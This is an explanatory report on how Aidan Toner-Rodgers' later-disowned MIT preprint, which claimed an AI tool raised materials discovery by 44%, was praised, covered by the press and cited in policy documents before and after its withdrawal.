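# How Aidan Toner-Rodgers' paper on AI and materials discovery was received before its withdrawal

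## What did the paper claim, and how did it reach its readers?

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper reported that an AI tool had increased the discovery of new materials by 44% in the laboratory of a large American company. Two prominent MIT economists praised it, major news outlets covered it, and people who write about AI and science used it as evidence that AI speeds up research. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or results.

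In that announcement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT did not explain what was wrong with the study, because student privacy laws and its own policy bar it from disclosing the outcome of its review. The paper's figures are therefore only what Toner-Rodgers reported and can't be treated as findings about AI.

### The reported experiment

Toner-Rodgers said his study took place in the research and development (R&D) laboratory of an unnamed US firm, where 1,018 scientists in 221 teams looked for new metals and alloys, polymers, ceramics, glasses and biomaterials. Without AI, a scientist would think of a candidate compound, decide whether it was worth testing, and then make and measure it.

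The AI tool took over much of the work of thinking up new materials. It was a set of graph neural networks, not a chatbot, and it represented each material as a web of atoms and the bonds between them. Scientists entered the properties they wanted, such as a particular refractive index (how much a material bends light), and the tool proposed recipes for compounds it predicted would have them. The networks were trained first on a large collection of known structures, then on data about the properties that mattered for a given use, and finally on the results of the scientists' own tests of the tool's suggestions. Even the best tools of this kind often propose compounds that are unstable or otherwise useless, so scientists still had to sort the suggestions and test the promising ones.

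After a short pilot, the firm introduced the tool from May 2022 in three waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists, about six months apart. It assigned teams to the waves at random. In a randomised rollout like this, everybody eventually gets the tool, but researchers can compare the teams that have it with the teams still waiting. By Toner-Rodgers' account, the firm chose this method because it was unsure what the tool would do and wanted to know whether to change its hiring and training.

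He estimated the effect with a standard equation:

y_it = α_i + ω_t + δ·D_i,t−l + ε_it

Here y_it is team i's output in month t, such as the number of new materials. The term α_i is that team's usual level, ω_t is anything that affected all the teams in that month, and ε_it is noise. D switches from 0 to 1 once the team has had the tool for l months, to allow for the time research takes. The term δ is the estimated effect of the tool after accounting for α_i and ω_t.

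### The reported results

A material counted as "discovered" once it entered the laboratory's internal database of compounds fit for use in a product. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more prototypes of products that used the new compounds. Before the rollout, a scientist averaged a little over 0.4 new materials a year, so a 44% rise means one new material about every 20 months instead of about every 28.

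The gains in materials and patents appeared after five or six months, and those in prototypes after more than a year. The 44% figure covers only the last five months of the data, not the whole period since May 2022.

Toner-Rodgers also reported that R&D efficiency rose by 13–15%. He defined efficiency as the number of prototypes divided by the cost of labour, other running costs and a share of fixed costs, with the cost of training the AI model spread over five years. The lower figure includes new equipment and the larger bonuses paid to scientists with the tool, and the higher figure excludes both.

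An example with round numbers shows how far apart these measures are. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 new materials, 100 patent filings and 100 prototypes a year, and call its prototypes per unit of cost 100 as well. With the reported effects it would change as follows:

| Measure | Before | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| New materials | 100 | 144 |
| Patent filings | 100 | 139 |
| Product prototypes | 100 | 117 |
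| Prototypes per unit of cost | 100 | 113–115 |

The paper's 44% figure, in the top row, is the increase in the number of entries in a company database. The bottom row comes closest to productivity in the ordinary sense, and its increase is about a third as large. Cost explains little of the difference. Most of it arises between the material and the prototype, where the increase falls from 44% to 17%.

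Toner-Rodgers gave three reasons why the prototype figure might be low: some of the new materials might not have reached prototypes yet, the tool might have pushed scientists towards harder, more original products, or prototyping might be a bottleneck. Any of these could be true of a real laboratory. But the prototypes were not products on sale, and he acknowledged that their eventual usefulness was uncertain.

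Toner-Rodgers reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists, described in the abstract as "nearly doubles", while the bottom third gained little. Several earlier studies of assistants built on large language models had found the opposite, that AI helped weaker workers most. He attributed the difference to judgment, meaning the ability to tell a promising suggestion from a bad one before testing it. He reported that the tool automated 57% of "idea-generation" tasks, which cut their share of scientists' research time from 39% to less than 16%, while the share spent judging candidates rose from 23% to 40%. Over several months, the scientists with the best judgment learned to test the good suggestions first, while those in the bottom quarter for judgment ordered their tests no better than chance.

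According to the abstract, 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work after the AI tool was introduced, chiefly because they felt that the work wasted their skills or had become less creative. That figure comes from a survey answered by fewer than half of the scientists (447 of 1,018). Toner-Rodgers ran the survey after everybody had the tool, so respondents were comparing their current work with their memory of what it had been like before.

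### Why the design looked strong

Teams that adopt a new tool early are often the ones that were already doing well, so comparing them with other teams can overstate the tool's effect. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the tool first. Toner-Rodgers reported that the three groups were similar before the rollout (in each, the average age was about 46 and the average time at the firm was about seven years) and that he had two years of records from before the first wave. He reported similar results using several other statistical methods. He also found no sign that teams with the tool were beating the others to the same discoveries, which would have made the gain look bigger than it was.

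The paper was also more convincing because it reported outcomes at several stages. Toner-Rodgers gave results for patents, prototypes, and an index of how close each material came to its target properties, and he said the index had risen by 9%. These results gave him an answer to sceptics who might object that AI merely produces more compounds and that most of them are junk.

In his conclusion he wrote that the paper "takes the first step" towards finding out how far AI will transform science and innovation, and at least one reader described its novelty in stronger terms. In Reed Smith's *Recent AI paper cites evidence that AI positively impacts scientific R&D*, a note for clients, the law firm called it "perhaps the first paper to provide 'real world,' causal evidence" of such a benefit. Earlier papers, in its view, had shown only that AI may be useful in drug discovery. (The note also has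 Toner-Rodgers himself randomising the tool, whereas the paper gives that role to the firm.)

The paper also appeared to contain a great deal of work. Ben Shindel, a blogger with a background in materials science, wrote in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* in May 2025 that the quality had seemed "stunningly high". He believed that the study was fabricated, and he listed the methods that had made it seem so good to explain how it took people in. They included measuring how far each new crystal differed from known ones, analyzing word pairs in patents to find new technical terms, and using a language model to classify the scientists' activities. That classification drew on what Toner-Rodgers described as more than 1.6 million entries in the scientists' activity logs.

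A careful reader could have spotted one weakness. The tool was introduced in three waves six months apart, so the last group would have had it from about May 2023, and no team was still waiting in the first half of 2024, the period the 44% refers to. The figure therefore could not come from comparing teams with and without the tool in those months, and had to rely on the equation and each team's earlier record. This is common enough in studies of this type and would not have discredited an honest one, but the experiment protected the most quoted figure less than the word "randomised" suggests.

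The larger problem is that all these safeguards protect against bias in real data. Randomisation and alternative estimators don't help if the records are false, and readers outside the unnamed firm could not inspect them.

### From a lunch seminar to a journal

In their November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart traced the paper's origins to late 2023, near the end of Toner-Rodgers' first semester at MIT. He told friends that an old classmate worked at a large materials company and that he might be able to get data from a big AI experiment there. The next semester, he took the idea to David Autor, an MIT labour economist. A draft existed by April 2024, and some of its figures differ from those in later versions.

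Toner-Rodgers first presented the paper on 4 June 2024, when a slot opened in a lunchtime seminar at MIT that usually featured more experienced doctoral students. About two dozen students and professors attended, including Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year. Toner-Rodgers kept working on the paper through the summer, and later versions included the survey on job satisfaction.

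The paper reached a wider public in early November 2024. Reed Smith cited a draft of 6 November with the figures that later became familiar. A podcast page of the same date, iblai's *MIT* (2024), linked to a copy on the conference website of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American economic research organisation. Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at an NBER seminar that month, and the audience received it well, according to Dugan and Lahart. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also reprinted the abstract in November, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). The abstract gives the 44%, 39% and 17% figures but not the 13–15%.

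The paper was posted on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, in late December 2024, according to arXiv's own record. Dugan and Lahart also place the posting in December. MIT dates it to November, probably because it confused the posting with the paper's release six or seven weeks earlier. The error does not affect the verdict on the paper, but people who discussed the paper in November were working from the conference draft or the abstract, and much of the early interest came before the arXiv version.

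Both versions were preprints, papers that an author makes public before any journal has reviewed them. Economists often call them "working papers," and in economics they can influence debate long before a journal publishes them.

MIT confirmed that Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, a very prestigious journal. Its editors would normally send a promising submission to other researchers for peer review, and these reviewers usually don't have access to confidential raw data. MIT did not say how far the paper had got in this process. In a statement that MIT released with its own, Acemoglu and Autor said only that no refereed journal had published the paper.

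The claim that the paper had got further comes from Shindel's blog, The BS Detector. He wrote that Toner-Rodgers' personal website had reported a "revise and resubmit", a journal's invitation to change a paper and send it back, and concluded that the paper was probably well on its way to publication. A physicist's forum post from the same month, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, repeats the point with an "apparently", but its author had drawn on Shindel's blog and may have had no separate source. The evidence for the invitation is therefore a line on the website of the man whose data MIT had disowned, though the claim may well be true. Many papers that receive a "revise and resubmit" are later published, but it is not an acceptance, and the reviewers who recommend it have usually not seen the raw data.

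## Why did leading economists praise it, and how did the press report it?

No journal had accepted the paper when two of MIT's best-known economists praised it in the Wall Street Journal. In *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, Lahart (2024) wrote that both were "raving" about Toner-Rodgers' research. "It's fantastic," said Daron Acemoglu. "I was floored," said David Autor. That version ran in print on 30 December, a day after the online version, which had a headline about a 26-year-old's "unexpected answer" and a photograph of Toner-Rodgers standing between the two professors. The following week, a blogger reposted most of the article as *New Research Shows AI Makes Some Workers More Productive, Innovative* (Low, 2025).

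### What Acemoglu and Autor believed

Acemoglu and Autor are friends who disagreed about how AI would affect the economy. Acemoglu expected it to add little to growth and to widen inequality. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which MIT Economics lists under August 2024, he estimated that AI would raise America's GDP by a total of about 1% over ten years.

Autor was more hopeful. He thought AI could narrow income gaps by letting people with less specialised training do work that now requires an expert. His example was a paralegal who, with AI and enough training, might take on many of an experienced lawyer's tasks and earn more. He told Lahart that giving people AI without that training was like sending them up in an aeroplane with no time in a flight simulator and then calling them bad pilots when they crashed.

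If enough workplaces could get gains like the 44% Toner-Rodgers reported, Acemoglu's estimate was too low. If those gains went mostly to the best scientists, AI wasn't opening up expert work in the way Autor hoped. But the results did support Acemoglu's worry about inequality. Lahart explained that pay tends to follow productivity, so a tool that mainly helps the top scientists should also widen the pay gap between them and their colleagues.

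Toner-Rodgers also argued that forecasts such as Acemoglu's "may be incomplete" because they ignore the long-run effects of faster research. Processing insurance claims faster raises output once, but faster research may matter much more in the long run because one invention can lead to others. Acemoglu expected any large effect of AI on science as a whole to be more than a decade away. Toner-Rodgers conceded in a footnote that his study did not address effects on that scale, but said it showed AI already speeding up research in particular settings.

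Lahart made a similar point with tractors. Engineers developed the petrol engine for cars, and it later transformed farming. Between 1930 and 1960, according to the Harvard economist David Deming, agriculture's share of American employment fell from 20% to 6% while its output grew fourfold. Lahart did not quote any opinion from Deming on the paper.

Neither Acemoglu nor Autor changed his mind. Acemoglu said he was "somewhat surprised" by the size of the gain, but noted that the laboratory's tool was built specifically for materials discovery, unlike ChatGPT and the other language models that companies were trying to use for all kinds of work. Autor still thought that AI could reduce inequality if workers had proper training. Both positions were reasonable, because even a flawless study of one company's scientists would give economists little evidence about other workers, such as paralegals,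 or about GDP.

### The contrast with earlier studies

Dugan and Lahart later wrote that the paper's "revelatory" finding was that the most successful scientists gained most from AI. Earlier research had mostly found that AI assistants help weaker workers most, narrowing the gap between them and their colleagues.

The Economist described this research in *Ascension, for some* (2025). Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice customer-support workers by 34% but did little for experienced ones, because it recommended approaches they already used. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, both of MIT, found that ChatGPT improved the work of weaker writers most, and that many of them did better simply by handing in its text unedited. Jonathan Choi and his co-authors found much the same among law students drafting contracts. Toner-Rodgers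 cited studies of programmers as part of the same pattern.

A made-up example shows how different his result was. Suppose a weaker worker completes 10 tasks a month and a stronger one completes 20, a ratio of 2. If AI raises only the weaker worker's output, by 34%, the totals become 13.4 and 20, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Toner-Rodgers reported an 81% gain at the top and almost none at the bottom, which would make the totals about 10 and 36 and raise the ratio to 3.6.

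The reversal was easy to believe because the materials tool gave scientists only candidates, and they had to know which ones to test, whereas a chatbot can give a poor writer a finished press release. It also fit what the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb had argued for years, that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction cheaper. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger wrote in February 2025 that Toner-Rodgers' findings reminded him of a talk Goldfarb had given at MIT in 2017.

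Other studies also found that AI helped stronger performers more. The Economist cited work by Nicholas Otis and colleagues on Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which an AI assistant raised the profits of stronger entrepreneurs by more than 15% while the profits of weaker ones fell. In an experiment by Alex Kim and colleagues, sophisticated investors earned nearly 10% more with AI's help, and less sophisticated ones earned 2% more. The withdrawal of Toner-Rodgers' paper removes The Economist's example from scientific research, but these two studies don't depend on his work.

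The paper had one result that was surprising to people who knew the research on chatbots, and it offered an explanation. Its main result, that scientists discovered more with a new tool, needed little explanation. Ben Shindel of The BS Detector, who later criticized the paper in detail, saw the press coverage when it came out but didn't open the paper because the finding seemed "reasonable and expected".

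### What the praise covered

Toner-Rodgers was the paper's only author. In its first footnote he said he was "especially grateful" to Acemoglu, Autor and two other economists, Jacob Moscona and Nina Roussille, for their guidance and support. He also thanked the participants in two seminars and 17 more people, including Noy and Zhang. Such thanks show whom an author talked to, but not whether those people agreed with the paper or had seen its data.

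Acemoglu and Autor had guided the project, though they were not co-authors. This gave them a better view of it than an outside reader had, but they were also praising their own student. In the text that Low reposted, Lahart called Toner-Rodgers an MIT doctoral student and did not mention that either professor had advised him. A reader could easily have taken their comments for the independent judgment of two experts whose own views the paper contradicted.

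The most likely reason for the enthusiasm, which neither short quotation gives, is in Lahart's own account: economists can study how earlier technologies changed work, but to know what AI will do they need careful studies of its use in real workplaces, and this appeared to be one. That would also explain how the two men could admire the paper without changing their opinions. Neither man said in his quotation that he had checked the data. In the joint statement that MIT published in May 2025, they said they had developed concerns "over time", had taken them to the university, and no longer had any confidence in the research.

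### Who else endorsed it?

Much of the other coverage in those months repeated what the paper said. Marginal Revolution printed the abstract, adding only the author's name and a credit to the reader who had sent it in. That brought the paper to a large audience interested in economics, but it wasn't an endorsement. The law firm Reed Smith went further and called the paper "very interesting", though its praise for the paper's novelty closely follows a claim Toner-Rodgers made in his introduction.

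Wladawsky-Berger endorsed the paper, calling its method "very innovative" and retelling its findings at length. He said the Journal's photograph had caught his eye because he had followed Acemoglu's and Autor's work for years. MIT also publicised the praise in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a short item for its school of humanities, arts and social sciences, in which Daniel (2025) reported on 10 January 2025 that both economists had "raved" about the research. Low's repost had already brought the quotations to another audience. The paper could therefore seem widely supported, although much of that support came from two remarks in one newspaper article.

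The blogger Ian Mulvany was more careful. Three days before the Journal's profile, he wrote in *data showing AI productivity gains in materials science* (Mulvany, 2024) that the preprint "looks rigorous, but I don't think it's been reviewed", and he wanted to know which laboratory it described and how the firm had introduced the AI.

### How the coverage compared

The first major report, Nature's *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024), came out almost four weeks before the Journal's profile. In January Toner-Rodgers discussed his work in *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a 52-minute episode of The Atlantic's research podcast "Good on Paper". The Economist published its article shortly after an AI summit in Paris in February. The last major piece, Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, appeared just over two weeks before MIT disowned the paper.

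| Outlet | Date | Angle | Caveats about the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 3 December 2024 | What happened when a firm gave AI to randomly chosen scientists | The firm is unnamed; a doubt from the materials chemist Robert Palgrave |
| Wall Street Journal (Lahart) | 29–30 December 2024 | A student's results challenge two eminent economists | One unnamed laboratory, a specialised tool and highly trained staff |
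| The Atlantic | 14 January 2025 | The author explains the benefits and drawbacks of AI in research | None in the episode's description |
| The Economist (*Ascension, for some*) | February 2025 | AI will help the best workers pull further ahead | None |
| Quanta Magazine | 30 April 2025 | What happens to scientists when AI has the ideas | None before MIT's announcement |

Lahart gave sensible caveats about how far the result would apply elsewhere, but he assumed that the experiment had happened. He reported that the laboratory had agreed to work with Toner-Rodgers and did not want its name published. That explained why nobody could identify it, but it also meant that readers had to rely on Toner-Rodgers' word. In the text that Low reposted, Lahart did not mention that the paper had yet to be peer reviewed. Neither did The Economist, nor Quanta in its original article.

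These three articles didn't quote anybody who spoke for the firm, either. The only person they quoted from inside the laboratory was an anonymous scientist who complained, "I couldn't help feeling that much of my education is now worthless." Both the Journal and Quanta printed the line, which made the study sound like an account of real people in a real workplace. But it came from the survey in the paper, so it was no more independent of Toner-Rodgers than the 44% figure.

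### Errors in the retelling

The Journal correctly described the paper's measures as patent filings and product prototypes. Quanta presented these early signs of useful research as finished results, writing that scientists with the tool had "obtained 39% more patents, and created 17% more products". Toner-Rodgers had counted patent applications because approval typically takes two years, and he wrote that more than 80% of the laboratory's earlier applications had succeeded. He had counted prototypes because a product can take years or even decades to reach the market.

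The same passage contained smaller mistakes. Quanta described the top scientists as those who had already patented the most materials, whereas Toner-Rodgers had ranked them by the materials they discovered before the tool arrived. Quanta also reported that these scientists "came up with new ideas even faster", but in the paper they stood out for how well they chose among the AI's suggestions.

Quanta also wrote that Toner-Rodgers got his opportunity to study the experiment in 2022, as a doctoral student at MIT. But he arrived at MIT in 2023, after two years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and first told friends about the data near the end of that year. By then, according to the paper's timetable, all three groups of scientists already had the tool. Quanta's date made it sound as if he had watched the experiment unfold. He was actually a first-year student when he first mentioned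 the data, which raises the question of how he got such detailed records of an experiment that a company had designed and run without him.

Quanta and the technology news site The Decoder, in *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, presented the 44% as the gap between teams with the tool and teams without it. Every team already had the tool in the months the figure covers, though random assignment makes the outlets' reading a natural one.

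The Atlantic's episode page exaggerated the paper's findings when it asked what happened "when AI took over these researchers' jobs". In the paper, the laboratory dismissed 3% of its researchers in the final month but hired more people than it lost. Wladawsky-Berger misread one of the paper's numbers. Toner-Rodgers reported that the time scientists spent evaluating candidates rose by 74%, to 40% of their research time, but Wladawsky-Berger wrote that they spent 74% of their time on it. Since they spent about 16% of their time generating ideas, that would have left about a tenth for experiments.

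Most of these errors made the effects seem larger or better established than they were in the paper. The errors matter less now that MIT has disowned the data, but they left some readers believing a stronger claim than Toner-Rodgers had made.

### How the outlets marked their pieces

After MIT's announcement, The Decoder published a second article, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, in which it acknowledged having covered the original paper. The Economist returned to the subject on 22 May 2025 with an article about what "the failure of a superstar student" reveals about economics. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* includes that article in its reading list. Wladawsky-Berger added a note about MIT's announcement to the top of his post but left his account of the paper unchanged.

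The Atlantic added an editor's note to the episode's description, saying that MIT had recommended the paper's withdrawal and that arXiv had removed it, citing doubts about the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". (An institutional review board is the ethics committee that has to approve research on people. In his first footnote, Toner-Rodgers had said that MIT's committee approved his survey, and had given an approval number.) The Atlantic also said that Toner-Rodgers had not responded to its request for comment. In October 2025 another podcast site still carried The Atlantic's original description, which described "a new study" showing AI's "profound impact on scientific productivity", with no warning.

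Quanta added a note at the top of its article quoting MIT's statement, and another at the end, dated 19 May 2025, saying that MIT had found "fatal problems" with the research. It kept the original wording but placed an asterisk at each of the six points where the text relied on the study. Three of those were in passages comparing other scientists' experiences and opinions with the supposed misery of the laboratory's staff, so the study had shaped more of the article than the three paragraphs that described it. The article's factual errors also remain. The sentence about patents "obtained" and products "created" now has an asterisk about MIT's loss of confidence in the data, but Quanta does not say that the paper never made those claims.

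## What was the paper cited as evidence for?

People who write for governments, central banks and investors also cited Toner-Rodgers' paper as evidence that AI speeds up research and therefore economic growth, widens the gap between strong and weak workers, and makes skilled work less satisfying. Most of them relied on only one of these claims, so the paper's withdrawal weakened some of their arguments much more than others.

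### AI speeds up research

The paper's earliest known use in policy came within weeks of its release. Dugan and Lahart report that somebody cited it in testimony to Congress in November 2024, but they don't say who the witness was or what point it was meant to support.

Five Google DeepMind employees cited the study in *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay for science policymakers (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that each breakthrough takes more researchers than it used to and that productivity growth has slowed in much of the world. They argued that AI could help by searching through far more data and possible designs than people can. In May 2025 they deleted their reference to Toner-Rodgers, called his study "now discredited" and admitted that they had missed the warning signs. They didn't say which point the reference had supported. Most of their examples are Google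 DeepMind's own systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, so their general argument doesn't depend on his study. But they also wrote that policymakers have little evidence about who uses AI well in science, and they listed its effect on scientists' view of their own jobs as an open question, which Toner-Rodgers had appeared to answer.

Toner-Rodgers' study was among the evidence on productivity in the economy chapter of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, according to an unofficial summary, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index Report 2025* (2026). In that chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Kariuki (2025) wrote that new studies had confirmed that AI raises productivity and "in most cases" narrows the gap between low- and high-skilled workers.

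That summary dates from April 2026, eleven months after MIT disowned the paper, yet it still lists the paper and its 44% result among "five rigorous empirical studies". It puts the gains from AI at 10–45%, and the upper end appears to come from Toner-Rodgers. It also lists his study as an example of a "consistent equalizing effect", although he reported that the gap between the best scientists and the rest had widened.

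The figures also reached investors through the AI Index. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck by the investment firm BOND, has a page on productivity gains with one chart about customer-support agents and another about "1,018 scientists". In the source note, BOND credits the customer-support study and the AI Index but not Toner-Rodgers, so an investor who had heard about MIT's announcement would have found no name on the slide to connect with it.

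The law firm Reed Smith drew on the paper to advise its clients about patenting molecules discovered with AI. American courts have held that only a person can be an inventor, and the patent office's guidance at the time required a person to contribute significantly to every claim in a patent. Reed Smith therefore thought that the "synergy" between top scientists and the AI tool might be crucial to companies seeking such patents, and it recommended that they document what their scientists do at each stage. That advice was sound even without the paper, because it follows from the law on inventors.

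### AI widens the gap between workers

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited the paper in a speech opening a conference in Frankfurt on 1 April 2025. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) said that early studies had suggested AI helps lower-skilled workers most, but that in newer studies of more complex tasks, high performers gain disproportionately and in some cases less productive workers don't gain at all. She gave three examples of these tasks: scientific research, running a business and investing. Her footnote for scientific research cites Toner-Rodgers' paper.

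She took nothing else from the paper. In the speech's long passage on productivity, she cited one estimate that AI could add about 0.3 percentage points a year to the euro area's productivity growth and another of 1.5 points. Neither comes from Toner-Rodgers, and she never mentioned his 44% figure.

But Lagarde's point about high performers, which drew on a student's preprint, led to one of the speech's main conclusions, that inequality in the labour market is likely to rise even if AI helps more workers than it replaces. The trade newspaper American Banker based its headline on that conclusion, *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*.

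Without the paper, Lagarde's claim rests on the studies of business and investing, which The Economist had also paired with Toner-Rodgers' in February. The business study, of Kenyan entrepreneurs, supports her claim. Her footnote on investing is less convincing because the title of the paper she cited is about using AI to uncover corporate risks. She may have meant a different paper by the same researchers, their experiment with sophisticated and less sophisticated investors. Her conclusion could still be right, but there is less evidence for it than the three footnotes suggest. In July 2026 the ECB's online text still cited Toner-Rodgers without a correction.

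### The briefing for Congress

The Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff work for Congress, relied on the paper more heavily. Its short briefing of 27 March 2025, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, summarised only three studies, including Toner-Rodgers'. In each, a company had given an AI tool to some workers before others.

The other two covered software developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and customer-support agents using an assistant that suggests what to say. In both, the less experienced workers gained most. For example, support agents with two months' experience who used the assistant handled calls as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. Toner-Rodgers' study was the only one in which workers who were already more productive gained most. The Service thought the tools probably explained the difference,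 and concluded that much was still unknown about which workers AI would affect most.

The paper was also the only one of the three with evidence that AI can make people's experience of work worse. Support agents who had the AI assistant dealt with fewer angry customers and were less likely to leave the company. The scientists, by contrast, complained that AI was replacing parts of their jobs they enjoyed.

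The Congressional Research Service misreported the paper's finding on job satisfaction, writing that "those who were less productive" reported being less satisfied after the tool arrived. Toner-Rodgers had reported a 44% fall in scientists' satisfaction with the content of their work (a separate figure from the 44% rise in discoveries) and called it "fairly uniform". He added that AI had drawbacks even for the scientists who benefited from it.

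His 82% figure rules out the Service's version. Suppose 100 scientists answered the survey and 82 were less satisfied overall. Even if those 82 included all 50 of the less productive scientists, the other 32 would be in the more productive half, so at least 64% of that half were less satisfied too. The mistake may have come from his separate finding that pleasure in getting more done made up for some of the loss, especially among the most able scientists.

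For policymakers, it matters whether the best scientists were unhappy too. Training might solve the problem if only the weaker ones were, but if the best were too, a company could raise its output and still make the job less attractive to the people it most needs. Reed Smith had read the survey in the second way, quoting the 82% figure and calling for more research on a potential "brain drain".

The Congressional Research Service quickly corrected the briefing. The new version is dated 16 May, the day of MIT's announcement, although its file has a timestamp of 20 May. The Service removed the case study, told readers that an earlier version had summarised the paper, and quoted MIT's warning that the findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics".

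The correction changed the briefing's message. Both remaining studies found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and the only remaining evidence about how work felt was positive and came from customer support. The Service kept its remark that the findings show how much is unknown about who will be affected, but the correction had removed the disagreement between studies that justified it. The caution is still right, because two studies of particular tools can't show who will be affected in other jobs.

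### The argument for economic growth

The paper's most ambitious use was as support for the idea that AI will make whole economies grow faster. To get there from one laboratory takes four steps:

1. AI raised the rate of discovery in this laboratory.
2. It would do the same in other fields and with other tools.
3. The extra discoveries become useful products.
4. More productive research raises economic growth.

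MIT's announcement removed the support for the claim about the laboratory. If the data had been sound, that claim would have been much stronger than the other three, because the company had reportedly assigned the tool at random.

Extending the result to other fields means relying on one firm and one specialised tool from 2022. The firm may also not have been typical, because it had run a pilot before introducing the tool widely, and a company whose pilot goes badly would probably stop there. Toner-Rodgers claimed only that his results "may apply" to fields where researchers search a vast but well-defined set of possibilities, such as drug discovery, structural biology, genomics, climatology and parts of mathematics.

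A lot of research doesn't work that way. Griffin and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about AI in science, expected experiments to be harder to speed up if they need complicated laboratory work, involve human participants, or take a long time, as studies of a disease's progress do. For example, a tool that suggests a thousand promising drugs doesn't make patients in a clinical trial recover faster.

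The paper's own figures were 44% more materials but only 17% more prototypes, so the step from discoveries to products looked weak. If both had been true, the number of prototypes per new material would have fallen by about 19% (1.17 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.81). The paper contained no evidence about sales, as Reed Smith noticed.

Materials science already had a real example of this problem. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and simulations suggested that 380,000 of them were stable. In a footnote, Toner-Rodgers cited an analysis of those crystals by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has since called AI overrated as a near-term "miracle machine" for science but underrated in its long-term potential. It argues that AI produces far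 more ideas in materials science, but that laboratories and their funders must change how they work to benefit from them.

The last step has the best general support. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* describes productivity growth as typically the most important influence on long-term growth in the economy and in incomes. But this refers to productivity across the whole economy, which a more efficient laboratory affects only in proportion to how much research it accounts for and how much of that research gets used.

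A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an economy's productivity grows by 1% a year, that all of this growth comes from research, and that it rises in proportion to research output. These are generous assumptions. The reported gains would then have the following effects:

| Research affected | Gain in research output | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
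| All | 44% | 1.44% |
| All | 17% | 1.17% |
| One tenth | 17% | 1.017% |

The paper could be cited in support of very different estimates of AI's effect on economic growth. Applying its 44% figure to all research gives an enormous increase. Applying its prototype figure to only a tenth of research adds 0.017 percentage points of growth a year, about one twenty-sixth as much, and after 30 years the economy would be roughly half a percent larger than without AI. The paper's data couldn't show what share of research to use.

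The growth argument is still plausible. AI tools have improved a great deal since 2022, and a tool that helps with every stage of research could avoid a bottleneck at the prototype stage. But the argument always needed evidence from outside the laboratory Toner-Rodgers described.

### What bears on the question now

The paper's withdrawal removed one piece of evidence that AI speeds up research, but it didn't show that the claim is false. Even if the paper had been genuine, it wouldn't have shown that AI speeds up science in general. Researchers have since published a real randomised experiment on AI and scientists that is far larger but measures something much more modest.

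Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied preprints that scientists in 150 fields had posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They excluded papers whose authors had already posted a revision and randomly divided the remaining 31,020 into two groups of about 15,500. Authors in one group received an email with a link to a large language model's comments on their paper, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. Authors in the other group received nothing.

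Over the next month, the papers with AI feedback had 12.55% more revisions. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this came to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or only about 80 across the whole group. Since the other authors got no email, some of the effect could also have come from being reminded of the paper. Wang and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because the authors who got feedback went on to use language models slightly more in their later papers. Their average also includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

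The gains appeared mainly among less established researchers. Revisions rose by about 20% among authors with a weaker citation record and by 19% among those earlier in their careers, while Wang and colleagues found no clear effect among more established researchers. Toner-Rodgers reported the opposite pattern, but the two results wouldn't have contradicted each other even if his had been real, because the tools did different jobs. Comments on a draft are most useful to people who have few colleagues to ask. The experiment also measured revisions rather than discoveries, so it is better evidence about who benefits from AI feedback than about the speed of science.

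Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for the whole economy "early and mixed". In testimony to the Senate banking committee in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) called the gap between results on tasks and outcomes for the economy the "central analytical challenge". Toner-Rodgers' paper had seemed to bridge part of that gap because it followed research from idea to prototype inside a working company.

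## Who doubted the paper before May 2025, and why did few readers hear of it?

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the paper within weeks of its release. His main point was that the company's secrecy made it hard for others to verify the results. Nature reported this in December 2024, and Slashdot's *AI Boosts Materials Discovery By 44% at Major US Lab* (2024) repeated it in a summary. Palgrave also doubted how Toner-Rodgers had measured the "novelty" of the materials, as Ben Shindel later recalled in The BS Detector. It is hard to say when a compound counts as new. If a metallurgist slightly changes the amount of nickel in a known steel, the result might be listed as a new database entry without being much of a discovery.

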